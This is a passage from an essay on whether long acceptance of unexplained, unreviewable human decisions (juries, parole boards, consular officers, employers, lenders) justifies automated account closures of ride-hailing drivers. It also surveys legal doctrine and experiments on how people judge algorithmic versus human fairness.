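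Nebraska prisoners seeking parole had done slightly better two years earlier, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979). State law required the parole board to release an eligible prisoner unless it found one of four reasons to wait, such as a substantial risk that he would break the conditions of his parole. The Court agreed that this wording gave prisoners an expectation of release that the Constitution protected to some extent. But it held that the board only had to interview a prisoner and, if it denied parole, tell him why he fell short. The board did not have to identify the evidence it relied on, because parole depended on predictions and personal impressions that its members could not always put into findings.

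The Court distinguished refusing parole from revoking it. Someone on parole already has a job, a home and a family life to lose, and the first question in revoking parole is whether he in fact broke a condition. The Constitution doesn't bind the platform, but under this distinction the driver resembles someone whose parole has been revoked.

Even clemency is not completely beyond the courts. In *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the Constitution provides some safeguards in clemency proceedings. She wrote that a court might intervene if an official decided by flipping a coin. Under her view, a board can still refuse almost anyone, as long as it actually considers the request.

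Connecticut has since required the board by statute to explain its refusals, which the Supreme Court had declined to require under the Constitution. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (1999) told legislators that nothing in the state or federal constitution prevented them from imposing this requirement. Kirby (2025), in *Connecticut Laws Governing Pardons and Parole*, reports that when the board refuses a pardon, it must now state in writing the factors it considered and the ones the applicant failed to satisfy. If it refuses parole after a hearing, it must state specific reasons on the record, but the prisoner cannot appeal.

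The prisoner in *Dumschat* might not have benefited much from the change. He wanted a shorter sentence, not a pardon, and a policy of the Connecticut Board of Pardons and Paroles leaves such requests to the board's "sole discretion". But the policy requires a majority of a panel to agree, so no single member can decide alone.

### Visa refusals

Sandra Muñoz, an American lawyer, married Luis Asencio-Cordero, a citizen of El Salvador, in 2010. He had entered the United States without inspection, so he had to go back to El Salvador to apply for a visa. In December 2015 a consular officer refused it, citing a legal provision about people who intend to engage in "unlawful activity" but giving no details. Asencio-Cordero had no criminal record.

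According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the couple then guessed that the officer had mistaken the husband's tattoos, which included Our Lady of Guadalupe and Sigmund Freud, for signs of gang membership. They sent the government an opinion from a gang expert, who found no connection to any gang. The government kept to its decision. It confirmed only after they sued that the officer had relied partly on the tattoos and believed the husband belonged to the gang MS-13.

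American courts generally do not review visa refusals, but other officials may, and an applicant can send more evidence or apply again. The consul told the couple that he, consular supervisors and two parts of the State Department had looked at the case. If those officials were willing and able to change the decision, it was not strictly unreviewable. But the State Department had also told the couple that it lacked the authority to overturn consular decisions, which is some reason to doubt that they were.

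Muñoz argued that the government owed her, as a citizen, an explanation for refusing to admit her husband. The Court held that a citizen has no fundamental right to have a foreign spouse admitted, so she had no constitutional claim to an explanation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relies on national security and the long-standing principle that Congress and the executive control who enters the country. The statute requires consular officers to name the provision under which they refuse someone, unless the refusal rests on one of several grounds related to crime or security. Asencio-Cordero had therefore received more information than the statute required.

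Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, compared the consular system to a "black box" and cited government inspections of it. Managers in Bogotá had required officers to average 30 interviews an hour, or two minutes per person. In Santo Domingo, managers had failed to check 284 refusals in three months, 23% of those they should have reviewed. These figures come from particular embassies and don't show how carefully anyone considered Asencio-Cordero's case, but they suggest that a rule requiring supervision may be poor evidence that supervision takes place.

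She also pointed out that spouses who can apply from inside the United States get much more protection. Officials must give reasons for refusing them, and the spouses can eventually take the case to a federal court. Officials apply the same legal tests to applicants abroad, so it must be possible to explain those decisions too. A defender of the consular system could answer that someone already living in the country has a stronger claim against it, and that some explanations would expose informants. The risk to informants justifies withholding particular facts more easily than withholding every reason.

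Political pressure sometimes reverses a decision that a court will not. In 1950 the Supreme Court allowed the government to exclude Ellen Knauff, the wife of an American war veteran, on secret information and without a hearing. The Attorney General later reconsidered under pressure from Congress and admitted her. The majority in *Muñoz* described this as the political process correcting a political decision. But Muñoz also had help from a member of Congress, and her husband still did not get a visa.

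### Dismissals and refused loans

Private employers have had some of the widest powers to make decisions without review. In *Payne v. Western & Atlantic Railroad* (1884), the Supreme Court of Tennessee said that they could dismiss workers "for good cause, for no cause or even for cause morally wrong". American courts treated this power as the counterpart of a worker's freedom to quit without giving a reason. Lenders had similar freedom, on the principle that nobody has a right to borrow someone else's money.

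This case for private discretion depends on having alternatives. A worker who loses one job may find another, and a second bank may approve a loan that the first refused. There were few other safeguards. A foreman could dismiss a worker in private and on the spot, without a hearing or anyone else's agreement. Of these practices, this one is closest to the manager's decision about the driver.

Legislatures have restricted employers' freedom to dismiss workers in stages. Congress prohibited dismissals for union activity in 1935, and dismissals based on race, religion or sex in 1964. These laws do not directly require an employer to give reasons to everyone it dismisses. But in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that once a worker has made an initial case of discrimination, the employer must give a legitimate reason for its decision. The worker can then try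 to show that this reason was a pretext. An employer that gave no reason at the time of the dismissal may therefore have to give one if the worker sues.

Britain went further in 1971 by creating a right to challenge an unfair dismissal. A tribunal can examine the employer's reason and whether dismissal was a reasonable response to it. Most employees must work for two years before they can claim, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 will reduce this to six months starting in January 2027.

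### Why decision-makers withhold reasons

The justifications for these practices mostly concern who should have power over juries, prisoners, borders and jobs. They don't fully explain why someone who has that power and has used it sensibly should withhold their reasons. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer offers an explanation in *Giving Reasons* (1995).

Schauer points out that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If the manager tells the driver that she closed his account because he had fifteen long trips in a month, she implies that fifteen long trips would justify closing other accounts too. She can still make an exception, but she has to explain it. Someone who has seen only one case may not want to commit to that rule, because the next driver with fifteen long trips might work on an island with a single winding road.

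Peters regards this same effect as an advantage of human decisions, because people who give reasons tend to live up to them. Both views can be right. A decision-maker who does not yet know what the rule should be has a good reason to avoid the commitment, but one who wants to keep treating people inconsistently also has a motive to avoid it. The people affected cannot tell which kind of decision-maker they are dealing with.

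The argument is weak for juries, because each jury decides only one case. It applies better to a pardon board, which considers many prisoners every year. But a board with that experience should also be able to explain some of what it looks for, and Connecticut's board now has to do so.

In *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* (2015), Mathilde Cohen argues that giving reasons can conflict with other things we want from judges, including efficiency, clear guidance and sincerity. Suppose three judges agree that a claimant should win but disagree about why. They could publish three opinions, which would leave lawyers unsure what the law is, or sign one opinion that none of them fully believes. Cohen thinks courts have to balance the benefits of giving reasons against these drawbacks.

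Her point about sincerity applies well to juries. Jurors can agree that a defendant is guilty even though some trusted the eyewitness and others trusted the fingerprints, and a single statement of reasons might misrepresent half of them. The point gives less support to the manager, who decided alone and could have honestly explained her decision in one sentence.

### The growth of duties to give reasons

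People affected by unexplained decisions have often refused to accept them, and since about 1970 they have won some important cases. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged the way officials cut off their payments. They received notice, could object in writing, and could have a full hearing afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a hearing after the cutoff was too late for people who might have nothing to live on in the meantime. Officials had to let recipients speak and question adverse witnesses before stopping the payments, and an impartial decision-maker had to state the reasons and evidence for the decision.

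Justice Hugo Black warned in dissent that such duties could hurt the people they were meant to help, because if removing someone from the welfare rolls became expensive, officials might investigate new applicants for longer before admitting them. The Court soon became more cautious about requiring hearings in advance, notably in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), but *Goldberg* remains the law for welfare payments.

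The House of Lords moved in a similar direction in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993). In England, murderers received a mandatory life sentence, and the Home Secretary decided how many years they had to serve as punishment before being considered for release. He consulted the judges first but did not tell the prisoners what the judges had recommended or why he had departed from it. Stephen Doody and three other prisoners argued that this was unfair.

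Lord Mustill, with whom the other judges agreed, said that English law had no general duty to give reasons, but that fairness required the Home Secretary to tell these prisoners the substance of the judges' advice, let them respond, and explain any departure from it. Without reasons, a prisoner had virtually no way to find out whether the decision had gone wrong, and so could not make effective use of his right to challenge it in court. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled that the Home Secretary's power to set these prisoners' minimum terms was incompatible with the right to a fair trial. Since the Criminal Justice Act 2003, judges have set the minimum term in open court and given reasons for it.

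Legislation ended American lenders' freedom to refuse credit without explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion and other characteristics. It also entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons, both to discourage discrimination and to help people correct mistakes. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision, and it cannot explain a refusal just by saying that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score.

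The Act gives applicants no right to appeal. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her because of another person's unpaid bill can have her credit record corrected and apply again, but the bank does not have to reconsider its original decision.

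## What past acceptance can and cannot justify

A ride-hailing platform could defend its software's final, unexplained decisions about drivers by pointing out that people have long accepted such decisions from juries, pardon boards and consular officers. The platform might be appealing to consistency, consent, experience or the cost of doing anything better. These are separate arguments, and some are much better than others.

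### Consistency and consent

If nothing relevant distinguishes the manager from the software, consistency requires the same rule for both. It doesn't settle whether the platform may use either without review, so Vredenburgh needed further reasons for raising the standard for people.

Treating software like people can also lead to different results depending on which year's standards one picks. In 1884 a Tennessee railroad could dismiss a worker for a morally wrong reason, while a British employer today may have to justify a dismissal to a tribunal. The driver has no recourse if the platform claims the railroad's freedom for its software, but gets a hearing if it accepts the British employer's duties.

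Consent would be a better defence if people had given it. In *Of the Original Contract*, the philosopher David Hume attacks a similar claim about governments, that anyone who goes on living in a country has tacitly agreed to obey its ruler. He replies that people can consent in this way only if they think the matter depends on their choice. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages isn't free to leave. Hume says we might as well claim that a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

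A prisoner who wants parole is in much the same position, because no other board can release him. If he puts up with the board's silence, that is no evidence that he agreed to it.

The driver had more choice. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A driver who joined the platform knowing that software might close his account, with no appeal, would come close to this. But suppose the platform introduced the software in his third year, and he had to accept the new terms before his next shift. By then he had built his income around one app, and every other platform in the city might have had the same terms. His position would be more like that of Hume's man who is carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

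Hume thought that people come to regard a ruler as legitimate because his family has held power for a long time, even if it first took power by force, but he did not conclude that governments lack authority. People could also come to accept automated decisions because they have been in use for a long time. After twenty years, drivers might stop objecting to closures by software, but that would show only that they had got used to the closures.

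### What long survival is evidence of

The platform has a stronger argument from experience. In 1782 the politician Edmund Burke drafted his *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament* to oppose a motion to examine how the country elected members of Parliament, but he never delivered it. He argued that a nation's long success creates a presumption "in favour of any settled scheme of government against any untried project". He thought that individuals and crowds are often foolish, but that over many generations a people develops arrangements that suit it. He counted judges and juries among the institutions whose authority came from their long existence. Eight years later, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, he urged "infinite caution" before anyone pulls down an institution that has served society tolerably for ages, or builds a new one without proven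 models.

Burke's argument gives some support to letting juries have the final word. But juries have lasted as part of an arrangement that includes random selection and trial in open court, and nobody has centuries of experience with final jury verdicts without those safeguards. Software that closes accounts without a hearing is an untried project in Burke's sense, so his argument is a reason for caution about it. The argument supports the manager slightly more than the software, since foremen dismissed workers on the spot for generations. The software could gain similar support if it built up a good record.

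It is hard to tell whether a practice has a good record when nobody reviews its decisions. A badly built bridge falls down, but if a consular officer refuses a harmless applicant, the applicant stays abroad and nobody learns that he was harmless. Such a practice can last for a century while making many mistakes. Its survival shows mainly that the people with power to change it tolerated it. Burke told critics who thought the constitution a bad one to "look to its effects", which is good advice but of little use where nobody can see the effects.

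Practices can also survive because they suit powerful people. The electoral system Burke defended gave two members each to some nearly empty boroughs and none to large new towns, and politicians bought and sold seats. Burke asked whether Warwick, which had members, was any richer or freer than Birmingham, which had none. Parliament did not change the system until 1832.

John Stuart Mill argues in *The subjection of women* (1869) that the fact that a practice is widespread can be strong evidence that it serves a good purpose, but only if people adopted it or kept it up for that purpose, after experience of what works. He denied that men's authority over women had come about this way. He was so confident that he offered to let custom decide the question against him unless he could show that the custom owed its existence to something other than its soundness.

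The jury's freedom to acquit meets this standard fairly well, because England had let judges punish jurors and had seen the danger. A foreman's power to dismiss workers for any reason meets it poorly, because its defenders were the employers who gained from it. Many white Americans accepted all-white juries for generations, so the long acceptance of juries does not justify everything juries did.

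### When the cost of review excuses its absence

People have sometimes put up with unreviewable decisions because reviewing them would have cost too much. That can be a good reason, and a test in American constitutional law helps show when it is.

Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety and back trouble, began receiving disability benefits in 1968. In 1972 a state agency collected medical reports and told him by letter that he seemed to have recovered. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stopped his benefits. He could still have asked the agency to reconsider, then had a hearing, and then gone to court, with back payments if he won. But getting a decision after a hearing took more than a year, and he argued that he was entitled to a hearing before his benefits stopped, like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*.

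The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Justice Powell weighed three factors in his opinion: the importance of what the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Powell gave no formula, but the factors suggest a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that review would correct, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *K* the cost of review per decision. Then add review when

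*p* × *c* × *L* > *K*

The left side is the average loss that review prevents each time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of an agency's decisions are wrong, that review would correct half of those, and that each wrong decision costs someone $4,000. Review then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $4,000, or $100, per decision. That justifies a $20 check of the file but not a $300 hearing, since even a hearing that corrected every mistake would prevent only $200 of loss per decision.

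The driver has more at stake. Suppose a wrongly excluded driver loses $3,000 a month for six months, or $18,000. If 3% of the platform's closures are mistakes and a good reviewer might correct two-thirds of them, review prevents an average loss of 0.03 × ⅔ × $18,000, or $360 per closure. That is more than the $300 a hearing costs, so the hearing is worth holding. The calculation is the same whether a manager or software closed the account.

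Real figures are much harder to find. The two sides in *Mathews* gave rates at which reviewers reversed the agency that ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions. The low figure probably leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, and the high one covers only people who thought their case was worth pursuing further. Powell gave these numbers limited weight, partly because claimants could add new medical evidence as their cases proceeded.

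The justices also disagreed about how serious the loss was. Powell thought that disabled workers usually needed their benefits less than welfare recipients did, because eligibility didn't depend on being poor. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, called this speculative. He noted that after the cutoff a lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's home, and the family had lost their furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

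The cost of review depends on how many people ask for it. Powell expected most recipients to demand a hearing if their benefits continued until then. The platform could keep accounts closed during an appeal, which would give guilty drivers less reason to appeal. If 200 of the 1,000 drivers appealed, including all 30 innocent ones, the hearings would cost $60,000 and could prevent $360,000 of losses.

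*Mathews* does not support a system with no hearings, though it sometimes appeals to people who want fewer of them. Eldridge could get full review after his benefits were cut off, and Powell wrote that the Court had consistently required some kind of hearing before a person finally loses a property interest. A platform that used Powell's reasoning about cost to justify having no hearings would be applying it to a different question, because he was deciding when a hearing had to take place.

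### What cheaper review changes

A practice that was excused because review cost too much can lose that excuse when review becomes cheaper, even if the practice itself stays the same. Suppose video calls and digital records cut the cost of the agency's hearing from $300 to $80, and the hearing still corrects half the mistakes. It would then prevent more loss than it costs. Similarly, an embassy that once had to mail a paper file across an ocean can now send it to a supervisor in seconds, so it needs a reason other than expense to refuse a review.

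Cheaper review weakens the excuse for leaving decisions unreviewed, whether managers or software make them, and the platform may have even less excuse with software. If automation saves it $40 of a manager's time on every closure, it could spend that money on checking the closures. The check has to be able to find mistakes, though, and rerunning the same program on the same faulty GPS data would find none. Cheaper review makes no difference where cost was never the main reason for refusing it, as with the secrecy of jurors' deliberations.

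*Adaptable Due Process* describes changes in American welfare programmes that could require courts to weigh the *Mathews* factors again. Agencies now cut off benefits through automated decisions that are hard for recipients to challenge. More recipients have jobs, which they may risk losing if they take time off for a hearing, and cuts to legal aid have made them unlikely to get a lawyer.

Under this rule, if hearings become less effective, *c* falls and holding them looks less worthwhile. An agency could then cite the poor results of its own bad hearings as a reason to abolish them. It should first ask what a better hearing would achieve.

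Parkin (2019) argues in *Dialogic Due Process* that old procedures increasingly need updating to remain fair, but that under the Supreme Court's approach, people who sue for better ones need a lot of evidence. A welfare recipient is unlikely to have statewide error rates. An outdated procedure may therefore survive because the people it harms cannot prove how often it goes wrong.

### Mashaw's objection

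In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained soon after the decision that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process is supposed to protect. He thought the rule's omission of these values was more important than the missing data.

If a hearing is only a way to catch mistakes, listening to the 970 guilty drivers is a waste of money. But they may still have an interest in being heard, like the one the UK Supreme Court recognised in *Osborn*.

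According to Cass's (1986) review, Mashaw's later book, *Due Process in the Administrative State*, rejects both the *Mathews* approach and an older one, which compares a procedure with those that officials ordinarily use for similar decisions. Mashaw objects to the older approach because people can always dispute which decisions are similar, and because relying on tradition can prevent improvements. The argument from past acceptance has both faults. For example, the platform and the driver will disagree about whether the software is more like a jury or a foreman with a grudge.

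Mashaw would start from dignity instead. On this view, the state should not use its power to subject one person to another's will, and its procedures should preserve people's self-respect. Accuracy still matters, because people cannot plan their lives around arbitrary decisions.

Dignity is hard to add to the formula because it is hard to put a price on. If being heard were worth $200 to the average person, the $300 hearing in the first example would break even. But the right figure might be $2 or $2,000, and some people would find it insulting to be offered either. Mashaw admits that he has no algorithm for settling claims about dignity. Cass replies that they still have to be weighed against competing claims, with no obvious way to do it, and considers Mashaw's attempt at a theory the least successful part of the book.

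That is a fair criticism of the theory, but it doesn't justify the formula. If an agency uses the formula and finds that a hearing is too expensive, it still hasn't shown that people have no claim to one.

### Reversing the history

A more modest version of the argument from past acceptance is that people who tolerated unreviewable human decisions and now object to unreviewable automated ones may simply dislike change, whether or not the human practice was justified. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

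In one of the studies they cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one.

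Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias in moral arguments. Someone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing some quantity would have bad consequences should explain why the present amount is the best one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect the bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise or lower.

Suppose that software makes 30% of a platform's account closures. Someone who objects to raising that share to 40%, but also wouldn't want it cut to 20%, needs to explain why 30% is better than either. Someone who thinks the right figure is zero passes this test easily, because they would favor the cut.

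A looser version of the test is to suppose that software had always decided who kept an account, without reasons or review, and that the platform now wanted managers to decide instead. The managers would make as many mistakes as the software, and some would hold grudges. We can then ask whether anyone would want them to take over.

A person who would resist both this change and the real one, from managers to software, may just be attached to whatever exists. Someone who would welcome the managers prefers human decision-makers, and familiarity doesn't easily explain why. They may value the possibility of mercy, or they may be prejudiced against machines for some other reason, which the test would not detect.

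There can be good reasons to resist both changes. Bostrom and Ord accept that switching may cost too much, and give the example of the United States and the metric system. They also consider that evolution may have already brought a human trait to its best level, but point out that the environment may have changed since. A similar reply applies to Burke, because an arrangement that suited an eighteenth-century court may not suit a platform with a million drivers. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another justification for keeping things as they are, and that their test is useful in fewer cases than they think.

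The test also deals only with consequences. If someone thinks it is wrong in itself for a machine to take away a person's livelihood, imagining a different past gives them no reason to change their mind. Everyone who tries the exercise also grew up with human decision-makers, and may bring any bias this gave them into the imaginary world.

The imaginary history seems to work better as a test of whether the lack of review is justified. Drivers would probably ask why nobody could check the new managers' decisions, and the platform could not answer that managers had always worked this way. It might say that checking would cost too much, but the drivers could then ask to see the figures.

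## Whether the public reaction to automated decisions is a bias

Imagining a different history can show that people prefer familiar arrangements, but it can't reveal a prejudice against machines that has some other source. Psychologists and legal scholars have looked for such a prejudice more directly by describing the same decision to different groups of people and changing only whether a person or a machine made it.

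### What would count as a bias

Suppose people judge the closure of the driver's account more harshly when the software does it than when the manager does. That difference counts as a bias here if it remains when the outcome, accuracy, reasons, hearing and review are all equal, and if people would not defend it once someone showed it to them.

The second condition separates biases from values. Suppose a driver learns that the two closures were alike in all these ways. If he says that he hadn't realised this and that they now seem equally bad, his first reaction was biased. But he might still prefer the manager because she could have taken pity on him. He may be wrong about how much this matters, but he has named a real difference between the two. The difference must be real because people readily invent reasons for choices they never made. Praising the manager's insight into his character,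 for example, would not count as a defence if she had never met him.

People may also rate software as less fair because they think it makes more mistakes. If they are wrong about that, they have made an ordinary factual error, which a researcher has to rule out before calling the difference a bias.

Psychologists often call the preference for human deciders "algorithm aversion", and using the term can presuppose that the preference is a bias. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, quote a definition of it as a "biased assessment of an algorithm" and note that researchers can interpret lower ratings of trust or fairness as a sign of aversion. Someone who accepts that definition and interprets ratings this way could call a low rating biased without asking why people gave it.

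### How well people think they understand a judge

In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. In each of three experiments, about 400 people considered either a human or an algorithm doing the same job. Some immediately rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how the decisions were made. Others explained the process in detail before giving their rating.

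| | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants' video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

For judges, the gap shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. After trying to explain what a judge does, people found they could say little more about it than about the algorithm.

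Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume that a judge does the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. Having to explain a judge's decisions lowered the ratings by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. What participants were told made no significant difference to the ratings of an algorithm. Participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist also overestimated their understanding of radiologists less.

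This gap comes close to meeting the definition, because a simple exercise removed most of it. But it concerns understanding, and the driver could fully understand a decision and still object that nobody will review it. Correcting the illusion also doesn't make software look better. Ratings of understanding fell by 2.13 points for judges and 0.93 for algorithms, so people seem to have been overconfident about both, especially judges. A driver who tried the exercise might conclude that he didn't know how either the manager or the software made decisions, and want reasons from both.

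### The fairness of judges and officials

Fairness is closer to the driver's complaint. In 2020, Chen and colleagues had 1,710 Americans read about a man who loses a case. Depending on the version, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, has to stay in jail until his trial, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions also vary in whether a human or an algorithm decides, whether he gets a hearing, and whether the reasoning is easy to follow or too complex to describe.

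Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. The AI judge's average rating there was still about 4.2, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so on average people didn't rate it as unfair.

In the second experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning by 0.30. Neither helped the AI judge more than the human one, so the gap between them stayed about the same when they followed the same procedure. But an AI judge that offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning scored about as well as a human who offered neither, because the two gains together were about as large as the gap. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. It could help a court that can afford hearings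 only if software conducts them, though it doesn't help explain why people would rate two identical procedures differently.

Doubts about accuracy may partly explain the gap. The researchers told participants that both judges could predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy", but participants seem to have found this harder to believe of the algorithm. Chen and colleagues estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29.3% of the gap, and beliefs about whether the judge considered all the relevant facts for 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective account for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a say for only 2%.

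If these estimates are right, most of the gap does not come from a wish for human understanding. But they depend on strong assumptions that nobody can verify. For example, someone who dislikes AI for an unrelated reason may rate it as both inaccurate and unfair. Her dislike, not her doubts about its accuracy, would then explain the fairness rating. To test whether beliefs about accuracy affect fairness ratings, researchers would have to change those beliefs and see whether the ratings changed too.

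Henning and Langenbach found a gap that did narrow. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three refusals by public authorities. An asylum seeker wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student wanted to join a master's programme. An official had signed some of the refusal letters, while others said the decision was fully automated.

The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some only cited the applicable regulations, and some stated the general criteria. The most specific letters gave reasons particular to the mother's application, for example that the centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

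When the letters did not discuss the individual case, people rated the automated decision more than 0.47 points lower than the human one on a seven-point scale. When the letters did discuss it, the gap was between 0.17 and 0.21. That smaller gap almost disappeared for university admissions but remained at 0.26 or more for daycare. An automated refusal that explained why the applicant had failed scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's refusal without reasons. If drivers reacted the same way, they would object less to software that listed the fifteen suspicious trips than to a manager who told them nothing.

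It is unclear why specific reasons helped the software more than the humans in Germany, while understandable reasoning helped human and AI judges about equally in the United States. One possibility is that Chen and colleagues told participants only that someone could follow the reasoning, without showing them how it applied to John. A person who reads that three daycare centres are full can see that the refusal makes sense, and it then matters less whether a human or software noticed they were full. This would suggest that much of the German gap came from a suspicion that the software had overlooked something. The suspicion may be mistaken, but people who drop it when they see the reasons are not showing much of a bias.

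### Identical mistakes about loans

Participants in those experiments could not check how accurate the decision-maker was. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants could. It showed 179 Americans predictions of whether each of ten loan applicants would repay. Half the participants thought the predictions came from a credit analyst, and half thought they came from a statistical model. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid. Both groups saw the same four wrong predictions, all about applicants who had repaid.

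At the end, participants rated the model about a third of a standard deviation less fair than the analyst. They also found it harder to understand, although they had seen the same information. The two groups gave similar ratings until the first mistake, after which the model's ratings fell below the analyst's.

This is the fairness gap that can most plausibly be called a bias, because participants had seen that the model and the analyst performed equally well. But ten applicants make a short record, so a person who already trusted analysts more might reasonably continue to do so. A person might also think that a model will repeat its mistake with every similar applicant, while an analyst's mistake may be a one-off. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would defend the difference, so it is hard to say how many had such a reason.

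Some of the written comments suggest that participants did not judge fairness by the predictions themselves. One participant wrote, "Why let models take our jobs?", which is an understandable worry but is unrelated to whether the predictions were fair. Two others praised an analyst as fair after seeing predictions that had wrongly rejected every woman who repaid but none of the men who did.

Those predictions were from a version of the experiment in which all four mistakes were about women. In that version, ratings fell further for the model than for the analyst after the first mistake. When the mistakes were spread evenly between men and women, there was no significant difference. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish a model more harshly than a person for biased mistakes. This conclusion is less secure than their main finding. The four mistakes were randomly ordered among ten applicants,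 so the first came at around the second applicant on average, before most people could have noticed a pattern. Each version also had only about 45 people per decision-maker.

### When people are easier on software

People were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person in a study by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, which suggests that they aren't simply prejudiced against machines. The study described a company that hired almost no women as software engineers because either a personnel specialist or an algorithm had given women lower scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73.4 at the specialist's actions and 61.1 at the algorithm's.

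That result comes from 770 people. The researchers recruited more people after an initial sample of 240 showed no significant difference, a practice that can make a chance result look real. But they found the same pattern in several other samples, including 1,503 people in the United Kingdom and more than 150 technology workers in Norway. Even the technology workers who knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm.

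Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for their milder reaction. By the definition used here, that is probably not a bias in favour of machines. Unlike a scoring program, a personnel specialist can despise women, so people who are angrier at the specialist can point to a real difference. But the rejected women lose the same jobs either way, and they might reasonably want the public to be just as angry with the company.

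Even the finding about motives is uncertain. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, report four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. People's judgments may depend on what kind of algorithm they have in mind. In one experiment from Bigman and colleagues' other project, people were more outraged when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

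*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* gives further reason to doubt that people have a general prejudice against machines. In its experiment, 500 people shared out resources. They treated AI agents and other people similarly, contrary to the prediction that they would discriminate more against the AI agents. However, participants were giving resources to machines, which is very different from letting a machine make decisions about them.

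According to *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article with its own survey experiments, people often preferred an algorithm to decide, especially when it had advantages over a human. They responded more to the advantages and drawbacks of each decision-maker than to which was more accurate. They also tended to stay with whichever one the researchers had initially assigned. This last tendency looks more like a bias than most of the other findings, since few people would defend preferring a manager merely because a researcher had assigned one first. But it could favour software just as easily, and it resembles Californian electricity customers' preference for the service they already had.

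The kind of decision matters too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment on decisions at work. People thought algorithms and humans were about equally fair at assigning work and scheduling, but rated algorithms as less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, partly because they thought algorithms lacked intuition. Someone who objects to algorithms only in hiring and evaluation has a reason they can state and defend. Chen and colleagues, however, did not find a significantly larger gap for a prison sentence than for a camera. Perhaps people think every dispute before a judge calls for some human judgement.

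The driver's case involves both kinds of work. Measuring a route is mechanical, but deciding whether he is dishonest is closer to evaluating an employee. The same person might therefore trust software to flag the driver's trips but object when it closes his account.

### Participants and people affected

None of these experiments varied whether anyone would reconsider the decision. Participants may have assumed that a human judge's ruling could be appealed and an algorithm's could not, which could explain part of the gap. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier research in which more human oversight of automated decisions made them seem fairer, so people probably care about oversight. To test the reaction to unreviewable decisions, a researcher would have to tell both groups plainly that nobody would look at the case again. The researcher would then have to show participants the difference between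 their ratings and ask whether they stood by it.

Even with better wording, a participant's situation would not be like the driver's. Someone who reads a paragraph about John Smith for a small payment loses nothing when Smith goes to jail. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether Smith had received a hearing, which a real defendant would remember.

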